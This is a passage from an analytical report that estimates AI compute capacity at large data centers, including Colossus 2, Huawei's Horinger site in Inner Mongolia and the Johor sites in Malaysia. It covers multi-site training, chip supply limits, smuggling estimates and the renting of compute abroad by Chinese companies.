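The figure of 5×10^27 operations is an upper limit for Colossus 2, because several companies share the site, its buildings may not all be on one network, and some of its chips run finished models for users. A 100-day run on a third of the site would reach 1.7×10^27 operations, still about six times what the 81,000 H100e site could do.

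### Training across several sites

If developers can train one model across distant data centers, a country with twenty medium-sized sites is much better off than the calculation above implies. How well such training works depends on how much data the sites must exchange.

Usually, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the groups combine their changes before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, every step produces 16 trillion bits of changes. If the calculation for one step takes 10 seconds and a link between two sites carries 1 trillion bits a second, the chips then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, and training runs at less than half speed. A link 100 times as fast adds only 0.16 seconds. Developers can also reduce the waiting by sending changes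 while the chips are still calculating, or by exchanging changes less often, which risks making the model worse.

Distance adds a further delay, but a small one. Light takes about 6 thousandths of a second to travel 700 miles through optical fibre.

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles apart, with a dedicated network (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It did so partly because the two sites can draw electricity from different regions, so neither region has to supply all of it. Microsoft expects linked sites to finish training in weeks instead of months, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 769,000 H100e for the Georgia site, and the Wisconsin site adds 446,000. If the link didn't slow them down, the two sites together could do about four fifths as much computation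 as Colossus 2 in the same time.

Google has probably gone furthest in training models across multiple data centers. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster but described Google as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spans three states, according to Albergotti (2025) in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. This alone doesn't show that Anthropic trains single models across all three, since a developer can also run separate jobs at separate sites.

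TechYes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* quotes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses together but ran into lag and problems with mixed hardware. The attempt was in the Memphis area, so distance can't have been the main difficulty. Colossus 1 has three types of Nvidia chip, and when every group of chips has to finish before the next step begins, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones are done.

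Companies can train across sites if they plan for it, with fast links and similar chips at each end. It would be much harder for a country to combine twenty sites that different companies had built with different chips. According to Tesla Mag, Musk wrote in December 2026 that rental prices were rising sharply for large, well-connected groups of GPUs and falling for groups below about 5,000. This is consistent with small sites being hard to combine, but it is weak evidence because Musk is selling the large groups.

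### Who gets to use the compute

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies. Anthropic began renting part of the site in June 2026, and Epoch AI also lists Cursor, which makes programming tools, as a user. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that Reflection, another AI developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July for GB300s there. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, and pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for capacity at both sites. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity. The three contracts would bring in up to about $28 billion a year.

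Anthropic and Google both sell models that compete with Grok. Renting compute from a competitor is common. Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, and Meta rents from Google. A company whose models fall behind can still make money by renting out its chips, and one with popular models can add compute faster than it could build it. Foreign companies can also use US sites. The expected customers for Microsoft's Fairwater sites include the French developer Mistral, and Epoch AI lists G42, from the United Arab Emirates, among the users of the Lake Mariner site. A little of the compute that the United States hosts is therefore available compute for France and the UAE.

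The leading developers use a smaller share of the world's AI compute than their contracts might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These middle estimates total 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute then running. Colossus 2 now has more compute than all of Anthropic used then.

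Much of the rest runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or serves cloud companies' customers, including smaller AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that the leading labs will take a growing share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. When the analysis appeared in May 2026, the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

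Higher prices are a problem for universities, which have fallen far behind. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public ones.

US academics are not entitled to use Colossus 2 just because it is in their country. The government's main program for giving them access to AI computing is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It pools time on public supercomputers with computing that companies contribute. Researchers apply with a proposal, and successful projects get a fixed allocation.

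A project with 10,000 H100-hours can run eight H100s continuously for about seven weeks. Colossus 2 can do the same amount of computing in 24 seconds. If SpaceXAI gave academics 1% of the site's computing capacity for a year, that share would cover almost 13,000 projects of that size.

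## China: Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China, but its 81,000 H100e are only about 2% of the country's AI compute. Chinese developers have the land and electricity for far larger sites but can't get enough chips to fill them.

### How Epoch AI estimated the site

Crews began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, and Huawei has since built nearly identical three-storey buildings in all of them. Only some appear to be meant for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, told them apart by their cooling equipment. Modern AI servers have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so they need far more cooling, and the buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers. That leaves four finished buildings, two in the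 West zone and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI checked the 286-megawatt figure against the site's electrical equipment. According to Xataka, the substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators have a capacity of 230. Since a substation normally has to power the cooling as well as the computers, 286 megawatts may be slightly too high.

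A finished building can still be empty, so Epoch AI also looked for signs of running equipment. It found water vapour above a cooling tower, parked cars, and coloured smears around cooling fans, which show that the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. For Building 2, which did not, Epoch AI relies on a local government announcement that the building's completion filing went through around September 23, 2026, and allows three more months to install the servers.

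Finally, Epoch AI estimates the chips. About 76% of server racks in the wider Horinger development zone are reportedly occupied, and Epoch AI applies that rate to Huawei's buildings, which reduces 286 megawatts to about 216. It assumes the racks hold the chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, mostly the Ascend 910C, which equals about 0.76 H100e.

| Date | Newly running building | Total compute | Total IT power |
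|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 H100e | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 H100e | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 | 104,000 H100e | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 | 141,000 H100e | 351 MW |

Each step adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% range for the 81,000 H100e is 36,000 to 141,000.

Building 6 will add 135 megawatts of power but only 37,000 H100e of compute, because Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. That makes it slower than the 910C on this measure. Huawei gave the new chip a smaller processor, and Epoch AI thinks the aim was to get more working chips from each silicon wafer. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei depends much more on China's SMIC for the new ones, and SMIC's less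 mature process makes large processors expensive.

### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye put Horinger's compute at about 7% of Colossus 2's, comparing Horinger in August with the 1,112,000 H100e that Colossus 2 had reached by mid-June. Using Colossus 2's late November figure of 1,475,000 H100e lowers the ratio to 5.5%. Building 2 would bring it back to 7%, but only if Colossus 2 stopped growing.

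The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is smaller in power than in compute. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 has about 1,180, so Huawei would need about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 to match its compute.

Horinger's compute should grow by about 74% between August 2026 and February 2028. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will more than quadruple in that time, and Horinger's share will fall by more than half.

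### Other large Chinese sites

Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). Its compute is lower because its chips are slower. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with US export rules and has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. At that rate, Zhangbei would have more than 200,000 H20s.

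Zhangbei's H100e rating understates its capacity for inference. Its H20 chips have fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, are arguably better than the H100 at inference. Zhangbei could therefore serve more users than Horinger despite its lower rating, though it would be much worse at training.

The largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has described in detail is probably one built by VNET, a data center company, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100e now and will have 388,000 in late 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI labels this as speculative. The estimate assumes that all the chips are 910Cs, which would mean the site has about 160,000 of them, a quarter of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts for all of China. That is a large share for one site, so the estimate may be too high.

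Larger sites are still only planned. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that should eventually reach gigawatt scale. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there and use them only for inference. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today.

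Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, is building a campus in Ulanqab for two unnamed internet companies. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the first 120 megawatts took less than a year to build and cost about a fifth as much as comparable US projects. Envision plans 800 megawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2027, nearly as much as Stargate Abilene has now. With chips as efficient as those at Horinger, the finished campus would have about 380,000 H100e, compared with Abilene's 1,019,000.

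### Horinger's share of China's compute

If China hosts 10% of the world's compute, as the customs data suggest, it has about 3.8 million of the 38 million H100e running worldwide:

81,000 ÷ 3.8 million ≈ 2.1%

The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 gives a similar share. Excluding the chips rented abroad, it is about 3.6 million H100e, and Horinger has 2.3% of that.

ChinaTalk's lower total of about 1.8 million H100e inside China in April 2026 would give Horinger a 4.5% share. That share is better read as an upper limit, because it assumes China has added no chips since April. In April, only Building 1 was running, with 19,000 H100e, or about 1% of the total.

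Official Chinese figures roughly support ChinaTalk's total. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia had 277×10^18 operations per second of AI compute in May, about 17% of the national total. That implies a national total of 1.6×10^21 operations per second, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations.

Closing Horinger would lower China's share of the world's hosted compute only from 10% to 9.8%, so China's position doesn't depend on the site. Horinger, Zhangbei and VNET's Ulanqab site together have about 6% of China's compute, while the five largest US sites have about 18% of America's. Some of that difference could be due to large Chinese sites that analysts haven't found.

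### What limits larger sites

Huawei doesn't make enough chips for China to build a data center as powerful as Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100e. In compute, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even if all of it went to one site, that site would have only 60% of the compute Colossus 2 has now.

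The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

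Huawei's product range reflects the shortage. Half of the chips it makes in 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei intends them for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. That stage involves a lot of arithmetic but relatively little fetching from memory. Generating the answer requires faster memory, and Huawei makes the 950DT for that stage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek's order alone would take half of them.

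If Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even in a scenario Epoch AI calls optimistic, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than Nvidia is making this year.

Software is another obstacle, especially for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve because Chinese developers have few alternatives, which gives them a strong reason to find its faults and help fix them.

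Electricity is much less of a problem. Data centers at Horinger pay about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, a local official says in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). The industrial price in Beijing is around 0.80 yuan, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), from the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. In the United States, Morgan Stanley analysts expect data centers to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star.

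Cheap electricity also makes inefficient chips affordable. Suppose that the computers in Horinger's Building 6 draw 70% of their 135 megawatts on average. Their electricity for a year would cost

135,000 kW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $41 million

The building should hold about 76,000 chips, which would cost $1.5 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. If the chips used twice as much electricity, the extra electricity would cost less than 3% of their price each year.

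National totals also suggest that chips are scarcer than power in China. Világgazdaság, citing SemiAnalysis, reports 24 gigawatts of operating data center capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. The United States has 2.3 times as much power as China for data centers of all kinds, but about seven times as much AI compute.

New Chinese data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság. Huawei's buildings at Horinger, however, have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Building 4 was complete by February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but didn't start running until May 2026. A wait for chips could explain part of the delay, though the images can't confirm it.

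### Linking weaker chips and distant sites

Some analysts think counting chips one by one makes China look weaker than it is. Liao, in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, argues that Huawei's ability to combine many chips into one system matters most, whatever the speed of each chip. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has a peak speed of about 290 H100e, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them.

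Huawei's next system is due to connect 8,192 chips, too many to give every pair the full-speed connection that Nvidia provides within its 72-chip system. Huawei will put 64 chips in each rack, group 16 racks into a pod, and connect eight pods. Data going to a distant chip will have to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Developers will have to arrange the work so that chips exchange most of their data with nearby chips.

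Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement well. Each is divided into many parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and calculates less. The chips then exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so a slower link matters less.

There is also some evidence that Chinese chips can handle large training jobs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a report by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Horinger has more than twice that many chips.

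Better links let developers use more of each chip's rated speed, but they don't add chips. Even if Huawei's customers got twice as much out of each H100e as Nvidia's customers, the chips Huawei makes this year would do less than 8% as much work as Nvidia's. Better links could make a site like Horinger much more useful without bringing China's total close to America's.

China is also trying to coordinate its sites nationally through a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which moves computing work from the crowded eastern cities to regions with more land and energy. Horinger belongs to one of the programme's hubs. According to OKDIARIO's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*, the National Data Administration says that the eight hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI compute at the end of 2025.

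In December 2025, China also launched a research network connecting 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports the operators' claim that computing across the network is 98% as efficient as in a single data center. The claim is plausible for jobs that exchange little data between cities. Training one large model across the cities would be much harder, partly because the chips differ. SpaceX reportedly struggled to combine three types of Nvidia chip in one metropolitan area, and ChinaTalk lists nine Chinese chipmakers besides Huawei.

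The network could help more by using idle chips. ABC Color cites an estimate by the internet company Tencent that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average. Raising utilization from 30% to 60% would give users as much extra compute as doubling the number of chips. This would work only if the idle chips were good enough for the jobs waiting elsewhere, and some probably aren't. According to Trivium China, the central government has repeatedly warned local officials against building too many low-quality data centers.

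### Imported and smuggled chips

Huawei is only one source of the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's count from April 2026 separates the sources.

| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |

Chinese companies legally bought Nvidia's A100 until the United States restricted it in October 2022. They then bought slightly weaker versions of the A100 and H100 until the United States restricted those too, a year later, and next they bought the H20. They had acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a license for them. H20s make up almost half of the legal total.

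Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about eight times Horinger's compute and would be roughly a third of China's total.

To estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China, Epoch AI first added up the chips reported in court cases and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and a Bloomberg investigation suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than were in its data centers. Epoch AI discounted these figures because they are mostly unproven allegations. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming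 that between 10 and 80% of smuggling is detected, and arrived at about 530,000 H100e.

The other method started from China's black market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got about 700,000 chips. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and investigators have missed. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

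Licensed H200 sales could matter more than any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal 3 million H100e, or 37 times Horinger's compute.

US approval doesn't guarantee that the chips reach China. Tom's Hardware reports that US rules require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. A company can't obey both. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, and ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its April count because nobody had confirmed them.

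### Who can use the compute

The largest internet companies have the best access to chips because they can use the full capacity of a site. Alibaba, for example, owns the chips at Zhangbei and probably uses them itself. The largest companies can also rent chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, where they can use Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China.

Cottier and Bye think that many kinds of customers share Huawei's site and that its servers are meant for both training and inference. China Mobile and several large banks have their own data centers nearby in the Horinger development zone. Smaller companies can rent capacity from local providers. One of these, Xuanwu Zhisuan, sells computing to telecom operators, cloud companies and game developers. It installs only what customers have ordered, plus 10% for busy periods, to avoid idle machines.

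The government encourages data centers to choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's by offering lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water, according to Világgazdaság. Customers of a subsidised center may therefore pay less, but they have to adapt their software to Huawei's tools.

According to ABC Color, local officials say that more than 80% of the zone's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away. Inner Mongolia supplies the electricity and water, although it has only about 2% of China's water resources. In Ulanqab, data centers used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's consumption. That share is small so far, but the city has 89 data centers running or planned.

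## Malaysia: data centers in Johor rented by Chinese companies

Malaysia hosts far more AI compute than its own companies and researchers can use. Three sites in Johor, the state next to Singapore, together probably have about 1.3 million H100e, or more than 3% of the world total. Chinese companies appear to rent most of this compute.

Johor's data center boom began with a shortage of space and power in neighboring Singapore. Singapore imports water and electricity, and Fortune (2025) attributes Johor's growth partly to the moratorium on new data centers that Singapore began in 2019. US export rules later gave Chinese companies another reason to come, since they could rent Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't legally bring into China.

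### Nusajaya, Kempas and MY06

The Nusajaya and Kempas sites belong to DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Shanghai data center operator GDS. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) reports the growth of Nusajaya, the larger site.

| Date | Running buildings | Compute | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 34,000 H100e | 50 MW |
| January 2026 | 6 | 282,000 H100e | 240 MW |
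| October 2026 (estimate) | 10 | 584,000 H100e | 473 MW |

Nusajaya now has about seven times as much compute as Huawei's site at Horinger, almost five times as much as VNET's site at Ulanqab, and 40% as much as Colossus 2. The October figure is a projection. The last four buildings looked mostly complete in April, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three more months to finish and another three to reach full capacity. In June, Epoch AI had projected only 490,000 H100e for the same date. Neither projection includes three older buildings on the campus, which Epoch AI doesn't count as AI capacity.

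Nusajaya's compute has grown 17-fold since the end of 2024. It has doubled this year, but its share of the world's compute has fallen from about 1.7% in January to about 1.5% now.

The third site, MY06, belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge opened the first phase in October 2022, and Baxtel's *Bridge DC* lists plans for a 15-building campus.

Epoch AI's estimate for a smaller site in Indonesia gives a rough idea of how big Kempas and MY06 are. ChinaTalk added up the compute that Epoch AI tracks outside China at sites linked to Chinese tenants. About 94% was at the three Johor sites, and most of the rest was at Oracle's data center on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. According to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), that site has three buildings, 72 megawatts of IT power and 84,000 H100e. If Batam accounts for the whole of the remaining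 6%, then

84,000 ÷ 0.06 = 1.4 million H100e in total

1.4 million × 0.94 ≈ 1.3 million H100e in Johor

Subtracting Nusajaya leaves about 700,000 H100e for Kempas and MY06 together. The result is sensitive to rounding and to what else is in the remaining 6%. If Batam had 5% of the total, the Johor sites would have 1.6 million H100e.

DayOne's own figures make 1.3 million plausible. The company had about 962 megawatts in service across all its markets in September 2026, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Malaysia provides 87% of DayOne's revenue. If it also has 87% of the capacity, DayOne has about 840 megawatts there, 360 more than Epoch AI counts at Nusajaya. The additional 360 megawatts would support about 450,000 H100e if the chips were similar, though some of the space is probably for ordinary servers.

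### The three sites' share of Malaysia's compute

To estimate the three sites' share of Malaysia's hosted compute, we need a national total, and one way to estimate that is from market shares. BeBeez reports that Bridge had 32% of Malaysia's built data center capacity in December 2024 and DayOne had 29%, counting data centers of every kind. If the three sites have the same combined share (61%) of the country's AI compute, Malaysia hosts about 2.1 million H100e.

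Epoch AI's satellite survey covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, but it probably covers a larger share of Malaysia's, because the country's three known sites are so large. If it covered only 46% there too, Malaysia's total would be higher, at 2.8 million H100e. That would be 41% of all the compute outside the United States and China, which seems too high for one country.

The total can't be much below 1.4 million either, since American cloud companies and other operators also have data centers in Malaysia. A range of 1.4 to 2.1 million H100e seems reasonable. The three sites would then have roughly 60 to 90% of Malaysia's compute. Nusajaya alone would have 28 to 42%, a much larger share than any single site has in the United States or China.

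### Who rents the sites

The best evidence about DayOne's tenants comes from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* reports that one customer provided 69.2% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. The prospectus describes this customer only as a technology company with a leading short-form video platform. According to ChinaTalk, it is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the news site The Information has also named ByteDance.

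The 69.2% covers DayOne's business in every country. Only 13% of revenue comes from outside Malaysia, so ByteDance's share of DayOne's Malaysian revenue must be between 65%, if ByteDance provides all of the revenue from other countries, and 80%, if it provides none.

Those percentages don't show who uses the AI chips. DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its tenants install their own servers (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*). ByteDance can put ordinary TikTok servers in the space it rents, and its 838 megawatts of bookings in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland are reportedly for video and e-commerce. ByteDance can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so any it uses at Nusajaya should belong to someone else. Epoch AI lists the owner of the site's chips as unknown.

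Oracle may own some of the chips. It is the second-largest customer of DayOne, a Singaporean company, and accounts for about 15% of its revenue. BeBeez reports that the two companies have worked together to serve ByteDance. If Oracle owns chips in a DayOne building and rents them to ByteDance, those chips would count as hosted compute for Malaysia, owned compute for the United States and available compute for China.

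ByteDance's link to MY06 is more direct. Tan (2022), in *Bridge Data Centres brings online first phase of Johor, Malaysia data centre*, identified ByteDance as the anchor tenant when the site opened, and Baxtel lists it as the anchor tenant of three later buildings. But the first lease predates the AI boom, and an anchor tenant doesn't necessarily use the whole campus.

The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes ByteDance's plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems with the cloud provider Aolani Cloud. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion and provide about 90,000 H100e. The systems may or may not be at one of the three sites.

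Intermediaries make the final users hard to identify. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge in Malaysia. The lease would have named Megaspeed but not its customers. Contracts can also end suddenly. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

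There is therefore strong evidence that ByteDance is the main tenant of DayOne's buildings. Chinese companies probably use most of the AI chips in them, but this is unproven, and any estimate of the exact fraction is a guess.

### How much compute China rents

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e abroad, roughly a fifth of China's total supply. Rented chips make up a larger share, about a third, of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are usually in much larger clusters than chips made in China.

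In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third of all China's compute. That estimate implied about 1 million rented H100e in a total of 2.8 million, while the November figures imply 1.2 million in a total of about 6 million. The share fell because the rented amount rose only slightly while the estimate for the rest of China's compute rose a lot, partly due to a change in ChinaTalk's model. ChinaTalk calls the new numbers illustrative.

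*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100e through the cloud. The upper figure is far above anything journalists or analysts have reported, and according to the post, the lower figure is more likely.

The three Johor sites have a capacity of 1.3 million H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China rents. The two figures come from different methods, and both are too rough for the difference to mean much. Other customers may also use part of the sites.

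Chinese developers seem to use rented chips for important work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent there than in the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers may have rented those chips or used smuggled ones.

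Sites in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk. That is more than eight times the compute at Horinger and about 80% of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to the US government for permission to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US export agency returned every application without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies can use abroad.

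### China and Malaysia by location and by use

Counting the rented chips toward China instead of Malaysia changes both countries' shares. The table uses 1.8 million H100e for Malaysia's hosted compute, near the middle of the range above, and 38 million for the world total. It is also based on the assumption that 94% of the compute China rents is in Johor, the same share as at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

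| Method of counting | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|
| By location | 1.8 million H100e (4.7%) | 3.8 million H100e (10%) |
| By use, if China rents 1.2 million H100e | at most 0.7 million (1.8%) | 5.0 million (13%) |
| By use, if China rents half as much | at most 1.2 million (3.3%) | 4.4 million (12%) |

Renting increases the compute available to China by almost a third. The uncertainty about tenants has little effect on China's share, which is 12 or 13% either way, but the high estimate of what could be left for Malaysia is nearly double the low one.

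Even the lower figure for Malaysia is too high, because customers of American cloud companies and other foreign users also rent chips there. If Malaysian companies, universities and agencies together used 50,000 H100e, an illustrative number, they would be using 0.13% of the world's compute, and Malaysia's share by location would be 36 times its share by use.

### What Malaysian developers can use

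DayOne's business model leaves little room for small customers. A Malaysian university with a modest research budget couldn't afford a contract, even if capacity were available. Contracts typically last 10 to 15 years, and tenants have to pay for the capacity whether they use it or not. One megawatt at Nusajaya supports about 1,200 H100e, and Epoch AI's cost estimate is about $38 million per megawatt, including the chips. DayOne's ten customers in Johor have booked a total of 1.4 gigawatts.

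Such a university needs a cloud company that buys the chips and sells time on them. YTL, a Malaysian infrastructure group, does this with Nvidia chips at its own campus in Johor. Its AI division has also developed ILMU, a language model designed for Malay. YTL's chips count as both hosted and owned compute for Malaysia, and local developers can rent them without leasing part of a building. An extra 30,000 H100e in a cloud like this would probably help those developers more than an extra 300,000 at Nusajaya.

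The government could also ask developers of new sites to reserve a share of their compute for domestic users. At a site like Nusajaya, 5% would be about 29,000 H100e. This condition is much easier to impose before a developer has a power connection and has signed its tenants.

### What Malaysia gains and bears

Malaysia's most visible gain is investment. DayOne plans to spend about RM28 billion ($6.9 billion) on expanding in Johor (Ganesan, 2026, *DayOne Invests Approx. RM28 Billion To Expand Malaysian Data Centre In Johor*). ByteDance has proposed investing RM10 billion to make Malaysia a regional AI hub, according to a minister quoted by the property news site Mingtiandi.

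Much of the money spent on an AI site leaves the country because it pays for imported chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya has cost $17.9 billion, including its hardware. Malaysia keeps more of what developers spend on land, construction, electricity and wages.

DayOne earned about $445 million in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, but the company as a whole lost $81.9 million. It may not be paying much tax on profits yet, though its Malaysian operations could be profitable on their own. The employment gains also look small compared with the investment. DayOne is opening a center in Johor to train more than 1,000 data center engineers over time, some for jobs elsewhere in the region.

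Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the computers' power use at the sites Epoch AI tracks, so Nusajaya, with 473 megawatts of IT power, needs roughly 570 to 710 megawatts in total. DayOne's bookings in Johor are about three times Nusajaya's present IT power, and other operators are expanding too. In December 2024, *Bain-Backed Bridge Data Centres Signs 400MW Power Deal for New Malaysia Facility* (Caillavet, 2024) reported an agreement to supply a single new site that would need almost as much power as Nusajaya's computers do now.

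Some developers may generate their own power. DayOne and a subsidiary of the national electricity company are exploring up to 1.5 gigawatts of generation and battery storage at a planned site in Selangor, near Kuala Lumpur. Oladimeji (2026), in *DayOne, TNB Plan 1.5GW Onsite Power For Selangor Data Center*, notes that the agreement is not binding. Water is also a constraint because many data centers use it for cooling.

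Malaysia is also exposed to US policy. The United States controls the supply of Nvidia chips, and in November 2026 it began requiring licenses for data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. DayOne's long contracts offer some protection if a tenant wants to leave, but perhaps not if the law forces a tenant out. Two of its customers are already on a US list of "Chinese military companies", though the prospectus doesn't name them.

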